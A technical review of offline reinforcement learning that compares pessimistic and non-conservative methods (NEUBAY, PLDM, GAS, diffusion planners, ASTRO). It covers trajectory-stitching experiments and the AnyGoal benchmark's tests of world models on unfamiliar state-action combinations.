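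Longer runs reduce the problem because the value estimate at the end of the run, Q(end), is discounted more. Suppose Q(end) is too high by 100 and γ = 0.99. In a five-step run, that error adds 95 to the estimated value at the start. In a 100-step run it adds 37, and in a 500-step run less than 1. In long runs, the imagined rewards supply most of the starting value estimate.

However, the supporting proof compares the estimate with the policy's value *in the learned model*. Long runs remove the error from Q(end) but leave the agent more exposed to errors in the dynamics, including model exploitation. NEUBAY needs another way to control these dynamics errors.

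NEUBAY ends an imagined run when the run reaches a state-action pair on which the models disagree more than they do on any recorded pair. It then uses its ordinary value estimate for what follows, with no deduction. Other algorithms have penalized uncertain regions more heavily. MOReL, for example, sends the imagined agent to a dead end with a large penalty.

This still restricts both states and actions, but only during imagination, and it depends on disagreement instead of density. Rare pairs tend to have higher disagreement, but every recorded pair passes because the cutoff is the highest disagreement in the data. The delivery robot's 12 moments on wet ramps would therefore be enough to let imagined runs pass through those pairs and others with no more disagreement.

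Disagreement was a reasonable guide to error in at least one case. For half-cheetah models tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, its rank correlation with accumulated prediction error was 0.80. The networks also normalize their internal signals at each step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. Without normalization, the predicted states grew out of control after about ten steps.

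In 21 of the 23 tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, a quarter of the imagined runs lasted at least 64 to 512 steps, depending on the task. The next table shows the results of changing one part of NEUBAY at a time. The D4RL column averages 12 datasets, and the NeoRL column averages nine. NeoRL's data come from more predictable policies than D4RL's and have narrower coverage.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion |
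|---|---|---|
| Standard NEUBAY | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| Cutoff at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| Cutoff at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |
| Small uncertainty penalty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| Large uncertainty penalty (5) | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| No memory of earlier steps | 75.8 | 66.8 |

The stricter cutoffs exclude the most uncertain tenth or hundredth of the recorded pairs. Agents failed under these cutoffs because their runs became too short, and their value estimates rose far above their actual performance. If each step had an independent 10% chance of crossing the cutoff, a run would last about ten steps on average. The result is weaker evidence for the objection than it appears, because it does not show that the excluded states were useful in themselves.

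The penalty results are a cleaner test of pessimism because everything else stayed the same. A small penalty made no difference to the average score in D4RL and lowered it by about five points in NeoRL, while a large one lowered it by more than 20 points in both. The last row is relevant to the bandit argument because it shows an agent without memory, which cannot try an option and adapt to the result. That agent did only slightly worse on D4RL and slightly better on NeoRL, so most of NEUBAY's success at locomotion must come from something other than adaptation during use.

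### Where conservative methods still win

NEUBAY scored lower on average than the best conservative method in every group of tasks. It averaged 80.1 against 83.6 on D4RL locomotion and 64.7 against 73.3 on NeoRL. On tasks that require a robotic hand to handle objects, it scored 21.1 against 28.1 for the best other method with a world model, and in the ant mazes 28.8 against 64.9. It still set new records on seven of the 33 datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. No single conservative method won everywhere either, so it is more useful to compare results by type of data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* sorts the datasets by the quality and coverage of the recorded behavior.

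| Recorded behavior | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The pattern partly matches the bandit. An agent has little to lose by departing from bad recorded behavior, and a heavy penalty significantly worsened the results on six of eight low-quality datasets. The penalty had little effect on datasets that included expert behavior. But the best results came with moderate coverage, where the training data was varied enough for the models to make useful predictions away from the most common behavior.

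Narrow data give the models little basis for such predictions. All 100 networks can then make the same mistake, and neither averaging nor the cutoff will reveal it. On data from a mediocre hopper policy, NEUBAY scored 54.2, while the best conservative method scored 110.8. Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY raised its score to 105.8, so pessimism protected the agent here from something that the Bayesian average missed.

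The ant mazes fit this explanation less well. They also have narrow data, contacts that are hard to model, and rewards only at the goal, yet adding a penalty made NEUBAY worse there. On the four maze datasets where NEUBAY had any success, even the smallest penalty reduced the average score from 43.2 to 5.0. A small deduction at each imagined step may outweigh the distant reward for reaching the goal.

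Earlier methods that succeeded without pessimism mostly relied on very broad data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* cites ordinary reinforcement learning that outperformed its data after training on 50 million recorded transitions from Atari games, and the planner MuZero Unplugged, which did well with 200 million. An optimistic version of another method did well on random half-cheetah data but worse on other D4RL tasks.

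Long imagined runs are also compatible with pessimism. ADM-v2, developed at about the same time as NEUBAY, generates entire imagined episodes and applies an uncertainty penalty to them. The long runs helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long runs could worsen performance when it was light.

An engineer would still have to decide how much pessimism a given dataset needs. The three datasets on which a penalty helped NEUBAY most each required a different penalty strength. The experimenters also chose two other settings for each dataset by running the trained agents in the true environment, which is common in offline benchmarks but impossible when only a fixed dataset is available.

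## Experiments on joining pieces of past trajectories

Suppose the operators often drove the delivery robot from the depot to the market, and on other days from the market to the hospital, but never from the depot to the hospital. Stitching means reaching a goal by joining behavior from separate trajectories, none of which covers the whole route. The robot would be stitching if it drove from the depot to the hospital by following the first route and then the second. Experiments on stitching are easier to interpret than most offline benchmarks because the experimenters know what the recordings lack.

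### Closed and open tests

The trip to the hospital is new as a whole, but every street on it is familiar, so a density threshold on states allows the trip. The threshold blocks it only if joining the recordings takes the robot somewhere new. This would happen if the recordings from the depot ended on the north side of a park, those to the hospital began on the south side, and nobody had driven through the park.

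*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) defines two types of stitching and two types of test. In exact stitching, the data contain a trajectory from the start s to a waypoint w and another from w to the goal g, but none from s to g. In generalized stitching, the data contain trajectories from s to w′ and from w″ to g, but no single waypoint connects the start to the goal. A test is closed if the agent can solve it without leaving the states that occur in training, and open if good solutions are likely to pass through states that never occur in training.

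Closed stitching achieves more than the behavior policy did while staying among the states that policy visited. Its success is therefore evidence against copying the recorded trips, and sometimes against a density constraint on the policy, as in the corridor where the behavior policy nearly always stepped left. But a limit on states need not forbid closed stitching, so only success on an open test is evidence against such a limit.

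Bortkiewicz and colleagues define their tests by support, so a route counts as closed even if it uses a junction that the operators crossed only 12 times, although a density threshold could still forbid that junction. The classification also depends on what the state includes. If the robot's state includes its destination, the data contain no examples of the robot leaving the depot for the hospital, so even the trip along familiar streets becomes an open test.

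### How values pass between recordings

Many agents choose actions by their estimated value, Q. Monte Carlo learning trains each estimate on what happened later in the same recording. Temporal-difference learning trains it on the next reward plus the estimated value of the next step:

- Monte Carlo: Q(s_t, a_t) ← G_t
- Temporal difference: Q(s_t, a_t) ← r_t + γQ(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})

Here G_t is the discounted reward over the rest of the recording. Suppose the market is three steps from the depot and two steps from the hospital, and a goal n steps away has a value of 0.9ⁿ. For the goal of reaching the hospital, temporal-difference learning gives the market a value of 0.81, then propagates it back along the other recording to give the depot a value of 0.59. Monte Carlo learning has no reward to learn from at the depot, because no recording that starts there reaches the hospital.

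Researchers have usually attributed stitching, the joining of pieces of past trajectories, to temporal-difference learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts temporal-difference learning with Decision Transformer, which learns to reproduce recorded sequences and may fail when no sequence contains the full combined trajectory.

But this account assumes that two recordings pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. A robot with dozens of sensor readings is more like the fly, so its value network has to assign similar values to similar states. A network trained by Monte Carlo learning can do that too.

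### Moving boxes on a grid

To compare the two kinds of learning, Bortkiewicz and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent walks around, picks up boxes and puts them down. It succeeds when every box is on a target. There are no walls, and the agent can undo any move, so it cannot get stuck. The agents trained by trial and error for 500 million steps, with no limit on their states or actions. The tests show what can happen when a task leads an agent away from its training states, although these were not offline agents.

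In the Quarters setting, training tasks require the agent to move all the boxes from one quarter of a 6×6 board to an adjacent quarter. The test requires moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agent can do this by exact stitching, moving all the boxes to an adjacent quarter first and then to the goal.

DQN, a temporal-difference method, succeeded almost every time with one box, both in training and on the test. Two Monte Carlo methods, CRL and C-learning, did much worse on the test than in training. With more boxes, only DQN had any real success on the test, but its success rate fell to 0% with four.

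Counting the possible arrangements of boxes suggests why. Suppose that during training the boxes always stay within the two quarters of the current task.

| Boxes | Possible arrangements | Share that training can include |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 100% |
| 2 | 630 | 74% |
| 3 | 7,140 | 41% |
| 4 | 58,905 | 20% |

With one box, the test has effectively no new arrangements, but with four, most arrangements are new and the agent can easily enter one by mistake. In a typical failure, it moved one box diagonally too early, while the others were still elsewhere. Bortkiewicz and colleagues examined individual runs and saw more failures of this kind as the number of boxes grew.

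This result supports confining agents to densely sampled states. A route through familiar arrangements exists for any number of boxes, and the agent failed because nothing kept it on that route. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest keeping agents closer to the observations they trained on, much as offline methods limit actions.

However, the agents had no world model, so their failure is little evidence of whether the new arrangements were predictable. A box moves the same way wherever the other boxes are, so a factored model could probably have predicted these arrangements easily.

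### Familiar states with unfamiliar goals

In the second setting, Few-to-Many, some boxes start on their targets during training, but none do in the test. The targets are part of the goal, not the state, so the agent has already seen every kind of arrangement and the test is closed.

Agents performed much better in these experiments. In one, they trained on a 5×5 grid with three boxes, one of which always started on its target. The temporal-difference version of DQN did almost as well on the test as in training, and the gap between training and test performance was fairly small for CRL and both versions of C-learning. A Monte Carlo version of DQN did poorly, probably because it explored badly. CRL also did well on a four-box test after training in which it had to move only three boxes. For all the methods in that comparison, the gap widened as more boxes started on their targets in training.

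Bortkiewicz and colleagues' classification of this as generalized stitching is debatable. If a state is just an arrangement of boxes, the three-box test has a shared waypoint: the arrangement after the agent has moved two of them. Reaching that arrangement is a training task in which the third box starts on its target, and moving the last box is the final part of another training task. The experiment still shows that Monte Carlo methods can stitch, but it is weaker evidence that they can join pieces that don't meet.

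The size of the value network mattered more than the choice between Monte Carlo and temporal-difference learning. Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged the network from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units. The Monte Carlo version of DQN, the temporal-difference version of C-learning and CRL gained the most on the test. But the researchers tried the larger networks only in Few-to-Many, where the states are familiar, so a larger network might not have helped the agents that got lost in Quarters.

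### Planning with a learned model

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, tested agents that were truly offline. They made 23 datasets from two simple navigation environments and compared six methods. Five learn a policy. The sixth, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), learns a world model that compresses each image into a code and predicts the next code from the current one and an action. To reach a goal, PLDM searches for actions whose predicted codes come close to the goal's code. It has no limit on states or actions, no uncertainty penalty, and no cutoff on imagined runs like NEUBAY's.

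In the Two-Rooms environment, a dot has to reach the other room through a door. About 35% of ordinary recordings pass through the door, but for one dataset the experimenters kept every recording inside a single room. The table shows success rates for two datasets of 3 million transitions each.

| Method | Good data | No recordings through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
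| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM did worst with good data. Without recordings through the door, it came second, but its success rate fell by more than half. HILP was clearly the best at stitching in this test, and it relies on a good measure of distance instead of a world model that predicts the next state. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy for moving in any direction through that representation.

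The data cover both rooms but not the crossing between them. The dot moves up to 2.45 pixels per step in a 64-pixel image, so the unfamiliar stretch is probably short. A limit based on distance from recorded states might allow the crossing. But a strict density threshold could rule it out and cut the dot off from half the map, much like the gaps that Li and colleagues placed on the critical paths of their maze.

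Sobal and colleagues also shortened the recordings from 91 steps to as few as 16, keeping the total amount of data about the same. The longest trips take around 90 steps, so no 16-step recording could contain one in full. HILP and PLDM still did well, but the methods that learn to reach goals from recorded state-goal pairs failed. Sobal and colleagues suggest that distant goals were out of distribution for those policies, because each training goal came from the same short recording as its starting state. This test is closed, since the short recordings together still cover the whole map.

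### Mazes with new layouts

The clearest open test in the study uses mazes on a 4×4 grid of cells. The agent sees its own velocity and an image of the whole maze from above. Each training dataset contains 1 million transitions of random movement, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, and the test layouts are all new. Because the walls are part of the image, every state in a new maze is new, and a density threshold on whole images could prevent the agent from moving at all.

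PLDM generalized well to new mazes after training on only five layouts, while the other five methods failed. Those methods performed even worse as the test mazes became less like the training mazes. When Sobal and colleagues trained and tested the methods on a single layout, all six succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the other methods failed because the layouts were new.

This is very close to the situation that critics of density thresholds describe. Each maze is new as a whole, but the agent's next move depends mostly on the walls nearby, and even five mazes may contain many of the possible local patterns. PLDM's network is also well suited to such patterns, because its encoding of a maze keeps the layout of the image, and it predicts each part of the next encoding from nearby parts of the current one. Something like factored dynamics is therefore built into the network. The experiment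 does not show how well PLDM would do with a network that had to learn this structure from data.

Mistakes in these mazes also do little harm. An agent that wrongly expects a gap in a wall runs into the wall and plans again. The mazes contain no hazard like a dangerous steel ramp that looks the same as a safe concrete one.

Planning also takes much longer than running a trained policy. A 200-step episode in Two-Rooms took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL. PLDM's 67 milliseconds per step might be fast enough for a delivery robot, but a larger model would need more time.

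PLDM has been less impressive outside simple navigation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated robot arm had to move a cube to a position 25 steps away. With one standard planner, a PLDM model succeeded in 62.7% of attempts, but an arm that did nothing would have succeeded in 56.0%.

### Stitching in larger mazes

OGBench, a set of benchmarks for offline agents that must reach goals, includes harder stitching tasks. A point, a four-legged ant or a humanoid must cross a maze after training on short recordings. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists recordings of 200 steps for the giant ant maze, where a test episode can last 1,000 steps. For the giant humanoid maze, the recordings last 400 steps and a test episode can last 4,000 steps. In AntSoccer, the ant must also push a ball to a goal.

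Recent methods have greatly improved the scores. The comparison below sets HIQL, a value-based method that chooses subgoals, against the best results from three newer methods. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents GAS, *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) presents ECD, and *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MCDC. The HIQL scores come from Zhang and colleagues' tests.

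| Stitching task | HIQL | Best score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant maze | 0% | 84% | ECD |
| Ant, large maze | 63.6% | 96.3% | GAS |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 88.3% | GAS |
| Humanoid, large maze | 23.6% | 79.8% | MCDC |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 54.6% | MCDC |
| AntSoccer, open arena | 14.2% | 82.8% | MCDC |
| AntSoccer, medium maze | 4.0% | 20% | ECD |

Small differences in scores between papers mean little. For example, CompDiffuser, an earlier planner, scored 77% in the giant point maze when Sun and colleagues tested it and 68% when Zhang and colleagues did.

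GAS searches a map made from the recordings. Like HILP, it first learns a code in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. It then groups recorded states that are close in this code and links neighboring groups. For the giant ant maze, this reduces a million recorded states to 1,966 points. A standard shortest-path search finds a route to the goal, and a trained policy moves the ant from one point to the next. Part of the policy's training rewards it for staying close to the recorded actions, which limits the actions it takes.

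The agent thus reached 88.3% by following a route through the neighborhoods of recorded states with a policy that partly copied recorded actions. It scored only 75.3% when Baek and colleagues built the map from all the recorded states, and 88.3% when they kept only the 8% where the recorded movement was most efficient. They selected states by efficiency, not density, but the result still shows that an agent can stitch better after discarding most of its recorded states.

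ECD and MCDC use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible path remains. The models learn only short paths, so they generate a long one as a chain of overlapping segments. When there are two ways around an obstacle, one segment may go left while the next goes right. Each segment is plausible by itself, but the joined path may pass through a wall.

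ECD addresses this by adjusting the ends of a segment when its middle does not fit. MCDC instead makes the starting noise of neighboring segments similar. In a simplified model where each segment goes left or right, two segments with independent noise agree half the time. If their noise has correlation χ, the probability of agreement is

1/2 + arcsin(χ)/π.

With the settings from Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, χ is 0.55 for most neighboring segments, which gives a probability of about 69%. In the giant ant maze, this change alone raised CompDiffuser's success rate from 65.2% to 76.6%, with no further training.

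These planners reuse short movements already in the data. Zhang and colleagues state that their method cannot supply a transition missing from the data. The maze results are therefore strong evidence that agents can go far beyond any single recording, but they give little reason to let agents enter unfamiliar places. That conclusion is less firm for the full state of an ant, which has 29 dimensions and probably never repeats exactly.

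The newer planners do not always outperform value learning. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that HIQL, a value-learning method, did better than its diffusion planner on some ant and humanoid stitching tasks. The paper suggests that temporal-difference updates were better at carrying goal information from one trajectory to another.

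### Generating joins that nobody recorded

GAS and the diffusion planners join recordings when the agent has to act. ASTRO adds new joins to the training data beforehand. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRO*, describe the method, which works in three steps:

1. A learned measure of distance picks a recorded state that the agent should be able to reach in a set number of steps from the end of a recorded piece.
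2. A planner proposes actions to cross the gap, and a learned dynamics model predicts where they would lead. The planner uses the difference between the predicted and intended states to improve the actions.
3. The predicted states and the actions go into the dataset, and an ordinary offline algorithm trains on the result.

On five OGBench stitching tasks, ASTRO raised the average score from 12.4 to 22.1 with IQL and from 15.4 to 30.1 with FQL, a newer algorithm that can represent more varied behavior. DiffStitch, an earlier method for generating joins, reached 13.9 with IQL and 18.1 with FQL. These scores are not comparable with those in the table above, because each of these tasks has a fixed goal and gives rewards. In the large ant maze, ASTRO raised FQL's score from 29.2 to 57.3. In the giant one, it raised FQL's score only from 5.3 to 10.4, and IQL scored zero with or without ASTRO.

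The learned distance made a large difference. Two states on either side of a wall may be close in a straight line but many steps apart. On four of the tasks, FQL averaged 36.8 with ASTRO, 25.9 with a version that chose nearby states by straight-line distance, and 31.8 with a version that left out the feedback from the dynamics model. This feedback also reduced the share of generated joins that broke the rules of the simulation. In the large ant maze, that share was 12.3% for a version that used a dynamics model without feedback and 5.3% for the full method, so some invalid joins still entered the training data.

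ASTRO is harder to classify than the planners. Each join ends at a recorded state, but the states in between are predicted, and they could lie in a region that other recordings cover well or in one that no recording reached. Yu and colleagues show that their method picks targets beyond those the behavior policy would have reached, but they do not report how dense the data are along the joins. IQL still imitates the better actions in its training data, so ASTRO, like MoCoDA, keeps an existing limit on actions and widens the data it is applied to.

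### Which results bear on limits on states

An agent can learn good behavior even from very poor data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) trained an offline agent to schedule factory jobs from schedules produced by simple rules, genetic algorithms and random choice. The agent matched or outperformed the methods that had produced its data. It even learned better policies from random schedules than from genetic algorithm schedules, because the random schedules covered more of the possible choices. A policy that stayed close to random choice would have scheduled badly. But the method still lowered its value estimates for actions missing from the data, and the experiment did not test limiting which states the agent could visit. Scheduling also suits this kind of learning unusually well, because every schedule for a given problem has the same number of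 steps and the reward directly measures each delay.

| Experiment | What was new | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Few-to-Many | Pairings of familiar states and goals | Imitation |
| Two-Rooms, short recordings | Long trips through familiar rooms | Imitation |
| OGBench mazes | Long trips made of short recorded movements | Mainly imitation |
| Factory scheduling | Better choices than the recorded ones | Imitation |
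| ASTRO | Predicted joins between recorded states | Imitation, and possibly limits on states |
| Two-Rooms, no recordings through the door | A short crossing | Limits on states, but weakly |
| Quarters with several boxes | Arrangements of boxes | Limits on states, in their favor |
| New mazes | The whole image | Limits on states, against them |

Most of the successes are therefore evidence against imitation. The two clearest open tests support opposite conclusions, but their agents differed in more than how familiar their states were. The box-moving agents relied on value networks and could not predict the result of a move, whereas PLDM could, and its network suited the way the mazes varied. This difference is consistent with the objection's second premise, that a model can predict some unfamiliar states accurately, but one experiment with each kind of agent is not a controlled comparison.

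A density threshold could also do more harm than the closed tests suggest, because they all let the agent use any recorded state, however rare. To measure that harm, experimenters would have to make the junctions between routes rarer in the data while keeping the routes on either side well covered.

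## Tests of world models on new combinations

PLDM's success in new mazes suggests that its world model predicted them well, but a planner can sometimes reach its goal with poor predictions. Several studies from 2026 tested learned models more directly, on combinations that were rare or missing in the training data. None of them tested a limit on states or actions, but their results are relevant to the objection's second premise, that models predict some rare states accurately.

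Ejaz and Bareinboim distinguish new combinations of features from new combinations of objects. A wet ramp combines familiar features of the ground, while a crossing with a dog and two cyclists combines familiar objects, if the robot has met each separately. Ejaz and Bareinboim describe the performance of current methods on new combinations of objects as relatively understudied.

### How AnyGoal keeps the parts familiar

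Suppose the operators drove the delivery robot at up to 2 meters per second on level streets but never faster than 0.5 on ramps. The logs then contain a speed of 2 and a slope of ten degrees, but never together. *AnyGoal*, a benchmark that Nam and colleagues released in October 2026, tests whether world models can predict such cases. It defines the space of possible combinations as

C× = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_K × A.

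Here Z_k is the set of values that the k-th part of the state takes anywhere in the training data, and A is the set of recorded actions. The joint support of the training data, C_tr, is the smaller set of combinations that the recorded behavior produces. A fair test of recombination uses only combinations in C×, including some that are not in C_tr.

The models train on recordings of an expert doing one of four base tasks and are then tested on variants with the same physics but a different goal.

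| Base task | Variant | What the variant requires | Contact with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: cross into another room | TR-Route | Following a triangular route | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block into place | Avoid-T | Reaching a corner without touching the block | None |
| | Stack-T | Placing the block with the opposite rotation | Yes |
| | Push-T Antigoal | Pushing the block away from its usual goal | Yes |
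| Insert-Peg: put a peg in a slot | Avoid-Peg | Moving the arm around the box without touching the peg | None |
| | Extract-Peg | Pulling the peg out and placing it elsewhere | Yes |
| Cube: pick up a cube and place it | Cube-Hop | Moving and turning the gripper without moving the cube | None |
| | Cube-Diagonal | Gripping the cube by opposite edges | Yes |

A factor counts as familiar if it passes three checks. At least 99% of a variant's values for that factor must lie within the range of the training values. This check does not apply to angles, because a circle has no natural endpoints. At least 95% of the values must have a distance from the training average, scaled by the spread of the data, no greater than the 99th percentile of that distance in the training data. At least 95% must also have an estimated density no lower than the training data's first percentile. Every factor in all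 eight variants passed.

A further test measures the joint density of state and action, again with a cutoff at the first percentile of the training data. It flags the moments that a density threshold on state-action pairs would forbid. The benchmark selects goals that lead the agent into these sparse regions, but it reports prediction error for whole variants, so the results do not show whether error grows as a combination becomes rarer.

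*AnyGoal* tests eight models. Five work from images. LeWM, SMWM and DINO-WM predict the next image's code, as PLDM does, while DriftWorld and IRASim generate the next images. The other three receive the true state from the simulator, such as the objects' positions and angles, so they cannot fail by misreading an image. Two are transformers. One, AdaLN, uses the action to adjust the network's internal signals, and the other attaches the action to its input. The third is a small generative model.

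The first measure is rollout error, the mean squared error after a model has run on its own predictions for 5 or 25 steps. The second is planning success. The planner tries 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, using the 30 best from each round to guide the next, and then carries out a 25-step plan without taking new observations. It can use up to two such plans to reach a state that the recording reached in 25 steps. In Push-T, for example, the block's angle must end up within 20 degrees of the target.

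### Free movement and contact

The table shows planning success in percent. It leaves out IRASim, which succeeded in only 5.3% of attempts on Push-T itself.

| Task | AdaLN, true state | Attached action, true state | Generative, true state | LeWM | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 89.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 |
| TR-Route | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.3 |
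| **Push-T** | 92.7 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 74.0 | 43.3 |
| Avoid-T | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 27.3 | 85.3 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Stack-T | 70.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 32.0 | 40.7 | 19.3 |
| Push-T Antigoal | 81.3 | 80.7 | 76.0 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 14.0 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 74.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 | 26.7 | 70.0 | 35.3 | 63.3 |
| Avoid-Peg | 92.0 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 28.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 | 68.7 |
| Extract-Peg | 16.7 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 18.7 |
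| **Cube** | 30.0 | 20.7 | 25.3 | 30.7 | 72.7 | 60.0 | 30.7 |
| Cube-Hop | 95.3 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 7.3 | 75.3 | 88.7 | 48.7 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 18.7 | 11.3 | 18.7 | 27.3 | 52.0 | 55.3 | 34.7 |

When given the true state, all three models did at least as well on the contact-free variants as on the base tasks. Most of the improvement probably came from easier goals, since steering around a block takes less precision than pushing it into place. But even without comparison to the base tasks, a success rate of 99% or more on Avoid-T shows that the predictions were good enough for that task.

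Every contact-rich variant lowered the success of the true-state models. The drop ranged from about 11 points for AdaLN on Push-T Antigoal to 57 on Extract-Peg. Harder goals could also explain some of it. None of the eight models is the simulator itself, so the results do not show how well the same planner would do with perfect predictions.

Rollout error is better evidence that the predictions themselves got worse. The next table gives the five-step error of the true-state models as a multiple of their error on the base task.

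| Variant | AdaLN | Attached action | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | 0.05 | 1.03 | 0.01 |
| Avoid-T | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Avoid-Peg | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Cube-Hop | 13.96 | 30.12 | 0.06 |
| Stack-T | 475.61 | 115.57 | 70.45 |
| Push-T Antigoal | 51.95 | 13.07 | 20.02 |
| Extract-Peg | 53.53 | 20.01 | 3.55 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 940.34 | 1,026.48 | 0.58 |

For the two transformers, contact multiplied the error by between 13 and about 1,000. These ratios depend heavily on a model's base error. On Cube, AdaLN's base error was 0.000056 and the generative model's was 0.052. Multiplying by the ratios gives errors on Cube-Diagonal of about 0.053 and 0.030. The generative model looks robust by this measure only because it already predicted the training task badly.

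Cube-Hop is the exception among the contact-free variants. The transformers' errors rose 14-fold and 30-fold, yet their planning improved. According to *AnyGoal*, a planner needs only one action sequence that works, and there are usually many when movement is free. The success test for Cube also ignores some of what the models predict, such as how far the gripper is open, so part of the error may not matter to the task.

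### What images add to the problem

Models that work from images can fail at the encoding step, before they make a prediction. The pusher and the block may each be in a familiar position but together form an image unlike any in the training data, and the encoder may encode it incorrectly. LeWM has the same kind of predictor as AdaLN but succeeded in only 27.3% of attempts on Avoid-T, compared with 100% for AdaLN.

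SMWM shares LeWM's basic design but avoided this failure, scoring 85.3%. Its training includes recovering the action from two successive codes, which pushes the codes to retain whatever the agent can control. SMWM also takes one past frame as input where LeWM takes three, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference. SMWM did at least as well on all four contact-free variants as on their base tasks and lost between 20 and 53 points on the contact-rich ones, which is close to the pattern for the true-state models.

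Unfamiliar images don't explain every loss, either. In TwoRoom only the agent's position changes, so TR-Route produces no unfamiliar images. DriftWorld's rollout error there fell to a hundredth of its base value, but its planning success dropped from 90.0% to 73.3%. *AnyGoal* suggests that small average errors can still distort the differences that matter when a planner compares predictions with a goal.

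### The expert shortcut

Suppose the operators always braked at the foot of a wet ramp. A model can fit all the data recorded there by learning that the robot stops regardless of the command its wheels receive. A model that has learned this will predict that the robot stops even when a planner tries full throttle.

Let T(s, a) be the true next state and π(s) the action that the expert always takes in state s. The predictor

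T̂(s, a) = T(s, π(s))

has no error at all on the expert's recordings, although it ignores a completely. Held-out recordings of the same expert would not expose it. Only a different action in the same state can, which is why *AnyGoal* treats recombination as an essential test of a world model. Real experts vary their actions somewhat, and that variation gives the training process a reason to use the action. The shortcut is most tempting where the expert hardly varies.

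To look for it, *AnyGoal* holds a recorded state fixed, replaces the recorded action a with each of nine alternatives a′, and averages the change in the model's internal representation φ:

S(s) = (1/9) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖.

The alternatives are all within the range of recorded actions. For TwoRoom, they form a grid of moves in each direction, plus standing still. In the peg task, actions are motor commands, so the experimenters picked commands that spread the hand's actual endpoints over a grid.

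In all four base tasks, LeWM was less sensitive to the action in states where the expert's behavior was most constrained. In Push-T, for example, the expert nearly always heads for the block when it is far away, and Avoid-T requires the agent to vary that movement. The lower sensitivity is consistent with the shortcut but does not prove it. Low sensitivity can be correct, for instance when a wall or a tabletop prevents an action from having its usual effect, and the test does not compare the size of the model's response with the true one.

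The foot of a ramp may be a very common state, in which case a density threshold on states would let the robot stop there and plan with a model whose shortcut ignores the throttle. A limit on actions would exclude full throttle there because no operator used it. The failure therefore supports limits on actions, or more varied data, but gives no reason to keep the agent out of rare states.

### Hallucination and coverage

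Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that such failures come mainly from poor data coverage. They built a dataset of 210 simulated tasks, with 65,600 trajectories and 427 hours of video, and trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks. To vary the behavior, they sometimes reversed, shrank, dropped or repeated the expert's actions, and added random behavior and human play.

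By hallucination they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what would happen. It takes three forms:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder misrepresents the scene before any prediction begins. It may redraw an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a different one.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the prediction hardly depends on the action, as with the expert shortcut.
- In scene-diverging hallucination, a longer prediction includes an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point.

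Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. One turns a predicted code into an image and back, and measures how much the code changes. Another measures how much a prediction changes between the last steps of generating it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion in the scene, because fast scenes raise all three. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with prediction quality was about 0.80 in absolute value.

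They also tested how well the signals separate tasks with a given failure from tasks without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Ignored actions | Diverging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Change after decoding and re-encoding | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability during generation | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Spread across random noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
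| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

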